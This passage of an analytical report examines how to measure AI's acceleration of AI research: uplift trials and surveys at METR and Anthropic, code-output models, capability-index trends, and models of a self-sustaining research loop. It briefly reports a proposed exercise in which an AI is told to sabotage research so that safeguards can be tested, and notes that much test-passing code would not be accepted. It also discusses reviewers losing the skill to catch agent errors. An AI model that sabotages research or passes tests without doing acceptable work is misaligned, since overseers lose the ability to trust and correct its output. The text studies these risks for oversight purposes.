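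The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. The notes beat the unimproved agent by 4.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points if the results are independent. All the methods worked on the same tasks, which could make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the notes still may not be better than the other methods. It is safer to conclude that three expensive methods showed no advantage over a cheap one.

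This experiment doesn't show that loops can do without verification, because Zhang and colleagues gave each method only the two or four most recent tasks to test on. If an old and a new agent are equally good and each has a 50% chance of passing any task, the new one will score higher on four tasks 36% of the time. Such small tests cost a lot and still let through useless changes. A test on several hundred tasks would cost more but would show whether a change helped, so a loop might do better to test rarely and thoroughly. The notes may have worked without tests because one short page can do only limited harm, whereas a rewritten harness can break every task.

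The shares in the table don't include any human review, because the agents tested themselves on tasks that a program could grade. A company therefore can't use them to estimate how much of its researchers' time will go on checking. They do show that when machines take over the checks from people, a company can run short of chips instead of time.

### Results that nobody understands

The checking time in these examples applies only if a person can understand the output. This can be hard even when the output is ordinary code, as with AIDE²'s final agent. The agent chooses among five strategies for drafting solutions, using a formula for 70% of its steps and a weighted lottery for the rest. Every five steps, it tries to improve its best solution with a different strategy. It also adds recurring error messages to its prompts, but only if at least 15% of the run's candidates have had bugs, a threshold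 the loop itself set.

Since Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of these parts matter, an engineer who adapts the agent to a product would have to change some of them blindly. The standard way to find out is to remove one part at a time and see whether the grade drops. If the agent has eight parts to test, each contributes 0.01 to the grade, and grades vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01, then by the earlier formula each version needs about 16 gradings. Testing the full agent and eight reduced versions would take 144 gradings, while the whole eight-day search took at most 100. Working out why an automated discovery works can therefore take more gradings than making it. A company may reasonably skip this work and leave the agent out of its product, in which case the measured gain doesn't speed up anything.

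The opposite danger is that people use such results anyway. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. Less practice weakens their review, and the usual records will not show it.

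Suppose 20% of an agent's outputs are faulty at first and reviewers catch 90% of the faults. A year later, the agent has improved and only 10% are faulty, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch 60%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 20% | 10% |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 90% | 60% |
| Outputs accepted | 82% | 94% |
| Outputs accepted with a fault | 2% | 4% |

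The agent makes half as many mistakes, and people accept more of its work in less time, but twice as many mistakes get through. The company would see the higher acceptance rate immediately but would discover the extra mistakes only when something broke.

One reply is that people have always relied on tools they don't fully understand, but a research agent is harder to trust than a compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into machine-level instructions. Chan and colleagues point out that high-level programming languages let developers write complex software without working in those instructions, and the software still mostly behaves as they intend. Programmers seldom read what their compiler produces, but it has a precise specification and millions of users who would notice its errors, whereas a research agent gets a vague request and may produce something that no one else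 will ever run.

Understanding an AI's output matters less when people can measure the result directly. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. That drop is good evidence that the fixes worked, even if nobody could explain each one. It doesn't rule out damage elsewhere, so engineers would also have to watch other error rates. An interpretation of an experiment has no comparable measure. If it is wrong, researchers may base further experiments on it for weeks before anyone suspects the mistake.

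A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it hides 100 errors in a batch of analyses, and the reviewers find 60 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, the batch contained about 50 genuine errors, and the reviewers missed 20. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the reviewers are losing their skill. Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of its working environment and counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. Both tests measure only how well the company catches errors that someone thought to plant, so subtle errors of a kind nobody has imagined could still get through.

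## Measure how much faster individual researchers work

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is to time them on similar tasks with and without it. Two easier methods are to ask people how much AI helps them and to count what they produce. Between 2025 and late 2026, estimates ranged from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. The tools improved greatly in that time, but the methods also measure different things.

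### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large, established software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Without the randomization, they might have used AI mainly on the easier tasks, which would have biased the result in AI's favor.

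The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while the developers would have guessed 48 minutes.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. One participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up will stay relevant for longer, because every survey of uplift relies on the same kind of judgement.

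### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February, METR (2026) called these data an unreliable signal and said the true speedup was probably larger.

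The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so the speedup is a factor of 1.9. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial will show no speedup.

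Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for four hours and finishes three tasks that would each take four hours by hand. Recording four hours for each task gives no speedup, while dividing the four hours among the tasks gives a speedup of 3.

Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. If so, the trial compared the time taken to produce work of different quality.

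### Speed, output and value

Even perfectly accurate task times would not show how much more useful work people do, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Writing a document takes one hour, and a code change takes five hours without AI or one hour with it. The engineer always spends half the day on each, which is the best split if the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × code changes. The engineer produces four documents and 0.8 code changes a day without AI, and four of each with it.

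| What someone measures | Calculation | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of code changes | 4 / 0.8 | 5.0 times |
| Speed on the tasks the engineer does now | (4 + 20) hours / 8 hours | 3.0 times |
| Value of the work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| Speed on the tasks the engineer did before AI | 8 hours / (4 + 0.8) hours | 1.7 times |

If we measure the speedup on the tasks researchers did before they had AI, we understate the gain in value, because we leave out the benefit of shifting to work that AI has made faster. Measuring it on the tasks they do now overstates the gain, because much of that work wasn't worth doing without AI. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work. The average speedup for the week is 0.9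 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if nobody needs the website.

The value lies between the two speeds only if people divide their time well. Someone who writes code because it has become fun may gain less than either speed suggests.

### What people report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. One of the value questions was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. Respondents reported a median gain of 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, they also put their gain a year earlier at 1.3 times and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

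METR gives several reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

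Anthropic reports a higher figure. In March 2026, it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should reflect the speedup on those projects, which is the lowest of METR's three measures of uplift. Anthropic's staff may really gain more than other people, since they had a stronger model before its release. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the tasks they do now instead.

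Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower". It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains. Anthropic still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Anthropic had first reported the figure in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the card didn't explain what "productivity uplift" meant. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything 4 times faster, including thinking and meetings, or as useful as having 4 times as many employees, which is worth much less. Redwood, an outsider, guessed with low confidence that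 the gain in the first sense was only about 1.55 times. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it and what the company's leaders believed.

The way a company runs a survey can also bias the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined an earlier, smaller survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The table with this question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

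Five people gave a different answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. A company could inflate an uplift figure in the same way by following up only with its most sceptical employees.

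We can't reliably use the error in the 2025 trial to correct surveys. The developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, about two-thirds of their estimate. Applying that ratio would reduce Anthropic's figure from 4 times to 2.7 and METR's value figures to between 0.9 and 1.3. But the error came from 16 people using much weaker tools, and we have no evidence that it stays the same as tools and users change.

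*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites newer, informal reports from Anthropic staff of a gain of about 12 times with the company's internal models. The models have improved since March, but the rise from 4 to 12 doesn't show how much uplift grew unless the staff answered the same question both times.

### From lines of code to uplift

Counts of output don't depend on anyone's memory or judgement. But Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, which was more than 80% in May 2026, measures how much of the coding is automated, not how much faster researchers work. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if it includes scripts and experimental code.

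The second count comes closer to measuring uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the true gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Average output per engineer can also change because the group of people writing code changes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by following the same employees over time. They found that these employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But people may adopt a tool just when they start a project that needs a lot of code, so the tool may not have caused the whole rise.

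In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what 8 times as much code would mean for research as a whole. Kwa used a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which a researcher's output is

*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1 − β)

where *C* is the amount of code, *O* the amount of all other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and β the share of time that coding took before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor *M* and the other work stays the same, uplift is *M*^β. Kwa assumed that coding took half of the time, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If it took only a quarter, uplift is 8^0.25, or about 1.7.

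Uplift is smaller than the growth in code because each extra piece of code adds less value without more ideas to test. It is larger than Amdahl's law predicts because researchers in Kwa's model can switch to projects that need more code, while Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work. The table applies METR's three measures to this model, assuming that coding became 8 times faster and other work no faster.

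| Share of time spent coding before AI | Speed on the old tasks | Value (Kwa's formula) | Speed on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

If coding takes up half of the time, a researcher who thought about current tasks would report a speedup of 4.5, close to the median of 4 in Anthropic's poll. The poll's median and Kwa's estimate of 2.8 could therefore both be roughly right. Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 does conflict with Kwa's, because both are for the same quantity, though Redwood's covers a slightly earlier period.

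Kwa also checked whether the uplift estimate depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so they must have become about 23 times faster at it to produce 8 times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 times is enough. Uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases because of a mathematical coincidence that occurs when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. The estimate depends much more on the share of time spent coding, which Kwa based on what colleagues and others found reasonable.

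The formula also assumes that each line of extra code is worth as much as a line of the code an engineer wrote before. Suppose an engineer used to write one unit of code and now writes eight. If each of the seven extra units is worth a tenth as much as the original one, the total is worth 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 units, so the formula should use 1.7 instead of 8.

| Value of the extra code, per line | Growth in useful code | Uplift if coding took half the time | Uplift if coding took a quarter |
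|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Half | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 2.75 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A tenth | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 would follow if the extra code were worth a fifth as much per line, or if all the code were equally valuable but coding had taken only about a fifth of the time. Anthropic could use its own records to check both possibilities.

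Some of the extra code is probably worth less. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete rewrite of a statistical analysis for a single check.

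Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth in code per person, which rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier. Some of the growth could still be code with little value. Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other work 1.3 times faster, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

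Kwa's estimate is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The calculation is most useful for showing which facts would settle the matter. The 8 times figure alone is compatible with anything from a slight gain to a very large one. Researcher uplift also does not equal the speedup of the whole company, which depends on computing power as well. METR assessed that speedup separately in October.

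### How to measure uplift without a no-AI group

One solution is to compare a new model with an older one, so that nobody has to give up AI. METR did this in its November 2026 pilot with a training script, randomly assigning people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 users needed 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't withhold tasks that AI helps with most. METR also counted only the hours people actively worked, which avoids the problem of timing several agents at once.

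The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people between 1.2 and 2 times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them between 2.2 and 3.6 times as fast. The task also had a clear score, so the result may not apply to parts of research that lack one.

A company could run a similar comparison on real work by giving a new internal model to a random half of its researchers a few weeks before the rest. If results vary between people by about a factor of two, the company would need about 22 people in each group to detect a gain of 1.8 times and about 230 to detect a gain of 1.2 times, using the earlier formula for regressions and swap tests, applied to logarithms. People share code and ideas, so randomizing whole teams would be better, but that requires a larger trial. The company should judge the value of the finished work without knowing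 which model people used, and count the time spent on review and rework.

Researchers still need to measure, at least occasionally, how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR suggests short, intensive experiments with higher pay. Letting participants skip tasks that would take 20 hours without AI would repeat the main mistake of the second trial, so the organisers could choose the tasks in advance or record every task that a developer withholds.

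Surveys can cover work that trials are too small to include. METR recommends that companies define the value they are asking about and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it better than people judge their own work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty research tasks, such as monitoring training runs. A survey could ask about uplift on each one. If the same people answer every few months, the company can also compare their forecasts with what they later report.

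Existing records could narrow the estimates further. A company could compare how researchers divided their time before and after they adopted AI, which would replace Kwa's guess of one half with a measurement. To estimate wordiness, it could have a model remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and compare how much remains. A study by Amy Deng, listed in METR's *Notes*, used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on their productivity gains. Transcripts are better suited to an upper limit than to an average, because people use AI most for the tasks where it helps most.

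Outsiders would have more reason to believe the result if the company didn't run the measurement itself. The independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed in the company could make the random assignments. They could also publish the questions, the definition of value and the planned analysis before collecting any data.

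## Measure whether a developer's overall progress has sped up, and why

Researchers can work faster without speeding up a developer's overall progress, because experiments still need chips and further gains may get harder to find. Judging whether progress has accelerated requires tracking how the developer's models improve over time, testing whether the trend has changed, and estimating how much of any change came from computing power, staff, new methods and AI.

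### Choose a measure and fit the earlier trend

A single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains. Epoch AI gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, then looks for the values that best fit the published results under the formula

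expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. The second ten points of ability add less to the score than the first ten, but the index counts them equally. Epoch can use models tested on both old and new benchmarks to place the benchmarks on the same scale, so it can extend the scale upwards by adding harder ones.

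The next step is to fit a line to the earlier scores and let its slope change at some date *t*₀:

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

The acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*, where *b* is the yearly gain before *t*₀ and *c* is the change in that gain afterwards. If a developer's models gained 12 points a year before *t*₀ and 24 points a year afterwards, progress is twice as fast. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the biggest change may be picking out a chance result, so the date should be fixed in advance or the test should allow for the search. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several kinds of curve and compares how well each predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the paper's four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

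A new trend is hard to measure from a few models. Suppose scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. With seven models spread over a year, the new slope has a standard error of 2.3 points a year, so an increase in the slope from 12 to 24 points a year would be clear. With three models over six months, the standard error is 5.7 points a year, and the same increase would be only about two standard errors.

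When Claude Mythos Preview scored far above trend in April 2026, some people concluded that progress had sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other explanations. The score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on the index. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, so Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.

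Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI links the change to more reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The AI systems of 2024 were too weak to have done much of the research behind the speedup, so a near-doubling of the pace is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

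### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough study of one developer is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

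METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier period starts at about the time of the break that Epoch AI found, so the baseline pace was already fast.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
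| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. The alternative analyses give a wider range, with hardly any acceleration at the low end.

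METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too steep and 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading and 1.9 the better estimate. Running old and new models from several companies on new tests that no developer could have prepared for would help to decide between these explanations.

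Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump harder to believe. It makes sense to include internal models because companies use them for research before releasing them. But analysts have to date all models the same way. If they date older models by public release and newer ones by internal completion two months earlier, a year of progress will appear to have taken ten months, and the pace will look 1.2 times as fast as it was.

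The acceleration METR found doesn't seem to be a result of METR looking for one. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What computing power can explain

An input can explain a break in the trend only if its own growth rate has changed. If a company doubled its staff every year before the break and still does, the hiring is already part of the earlier trend.

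*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR could check this against Anthropic's records. A rough calculation suggests that those records would have had to show an enormous change for compute growth to be the explanation. The calculation uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), in which the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability.

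They cite estimates that training compute usually grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. Taking 4.5 for compute, the natural log of effective compute normally rises by ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 2.6 a year, and 1.9 times that rate is 4.9. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, training compute would have to account for the other 3.8, which means growing about 47-fold in a year instead of 4.5-fold.

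The acceleration must then come mostly from better algorithms, data and training methods, which depend on research. Cotra worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to produce it. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that labour would have to increase about 10 times today.

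That is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With the growth rates above, a 3-fold uplift would make algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. So if individual researchers have gained much less than they think, either something other than AI caused much of the acceleration or the model is wrong.

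### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is substantially uncertain about this and thinks that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments can use far more computing power than final training runs. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to match.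 In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples effective labour and the company also triples research compute, software progress triples. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If a fifth of the total acceleration came from unrelated causes, which is consistent with METR's figure, AI's share of the total would be 0.8 × 55% = 44%.

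The right share depends partly on the question being asked. Anthropic may have added the computing power only because AI agents could use it. In that case, removing AI would remove both contributions, and a share of 80% would be reasonable. But if a government capped research compute without restricting AI use, the company would lose the contribution from compute. Tadepalli concludes that the lower share strengthens the case for such caps.

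AI's contribution to progress is harder to separate from that of new methods than from that of chips or staff. If a person has an idea and agents write the code, run the experiments and tune the result, the person and the agents both deserve some credit. For each major improvement, a company could record who proposed it, who did the work and how long similar improvements used to take. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish what share of their technical advances AI produced, but that would still require a rule for counting joint work.

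Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, though METR's conclusion that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year is public. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore has some evidence that progress sped up but has to rely largely on METR's judgement about the cause. Anthropic also did not give METR unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

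### The dispute over a factor of two

Three months earlier, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

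The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2. If it was as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2.

A twofold speedup can also mean either that progress is twice as fast as it used to be or that it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, but would have become 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI has made it 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. So METR could be right that the pace of progress has doubled while Anthropic is right that AI hasn't yet doubled it.

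The difference affects a rule Anthropic set for itself. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 policy has two conditions for recognising "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has.

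METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold of exactly two will cause such disputes whenever the measurement has an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could prevent them by stating in advance what it will do when the estimate is near the threshold. For example, it could commit to acting once the chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds 25%.

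### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, because most benchmarks need clear answers that a program can mark. Developers can also train models more easily on such tasks. Suppose that half of the abilities people care about are easy to mark and are improving twice as fast as before, while the other half are improving at the old pace. Progress has then sped up by a factor of 1.5 on average, but an index of only easy-to-mark tasks will show a factor of 2.

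Test scores can also overstate how useful a model's code is. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. The trend is still informative if this share stays constant as models improve, but the index will overstate the acceleration if models are getting better at passing tests faster than at writing acceptable code.

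Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI research could keep accelerating while the models' performance at, say, running a business improves no faster than before. A slow effect on the economy would therefore not show that the loop is weak.

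### OpenAI's figures and the rate of discoveries

OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research offers less evidence about acceleration. Its best-known figures, on how long agents work and how often they complete tasks, measure automation. In July, the company had also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research, but the share measures an input to research rather than its output. To compare OpenAI with Anthropic, an outside evaluator would need to fit the same index to OpenAI's internal models.

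Another approach is to count discoveries instead of using the developers' benchmarks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. Since then, AI systems have produced many proofs of open mathematical problems, so any count that ends in August is out of date for mathematics.

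The proofs are real discoveries, but they don't show that AI progress has accelerated. Suppose models gain a steady 12 index points a year and most open problems of a certain kind require an ability between 160 and 165. Models will solve almost none of these problems before they reach 160, and then most of them within five months. The number of discoveries also depends on how much computing power people use to look for them. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields, because a better training algorithm can improve the next model directly.

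### A simple model of the loop

If AI has sped up progress, the remaining question is whether that faster progress will keep producing further speedups. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* says this depends on whether AI's growing help with research outweighs the rising difficulty of further improvements.

Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the research effort, which includes people, AI systems and experiments. The growth rate of *A* is

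(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(−*b*) × *R*^*k*

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures rising difficulty, and *k* measures the returns to effort. If effort stays fixed, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*b*. If *A* stays fixed, each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^*k*.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*k* − *b*), which rises with *A* only if *k* is larger than *b*. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.7, the exponent is 0.3, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

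If computing power for experiments supplies half of the research effort and the stock of chips is fixed, *R* is instead proportional to the square root of *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*k*/2 − *b*). Growth accelerates only if *k*/2 exceeds *b*. With the same values, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and each doubling of *A* slows growth to 0.87 times its previous rate. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

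| Doubling of *A* | Effort grows with *A* (months) | Fixed chips supply half of the effort (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 20.9 |

In the middle column, the times shrink so fast that *A* would become infinite after about 64 months. Real systems would reach some limit first, but the model shows how a loop could go through many generations in a short time.

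AI can still have a lasting effect in the right-hand column. If the company keeps adding chips at a steady rate *e*, setting the change in the growth rate to zero gives long-run growth of 2.5*e*, compared with 0.71*e* with a fixed human staff in place of AI systems. AI would make progress 3.5 times as fast permanently, without starting a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. A lasting speedup is therefore not enough to show that *k*/2 exceeds *b*.

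### What current estimates imply

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, tried to measure whether the loop is strong enough. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. Their condition is

return to research × gain in effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

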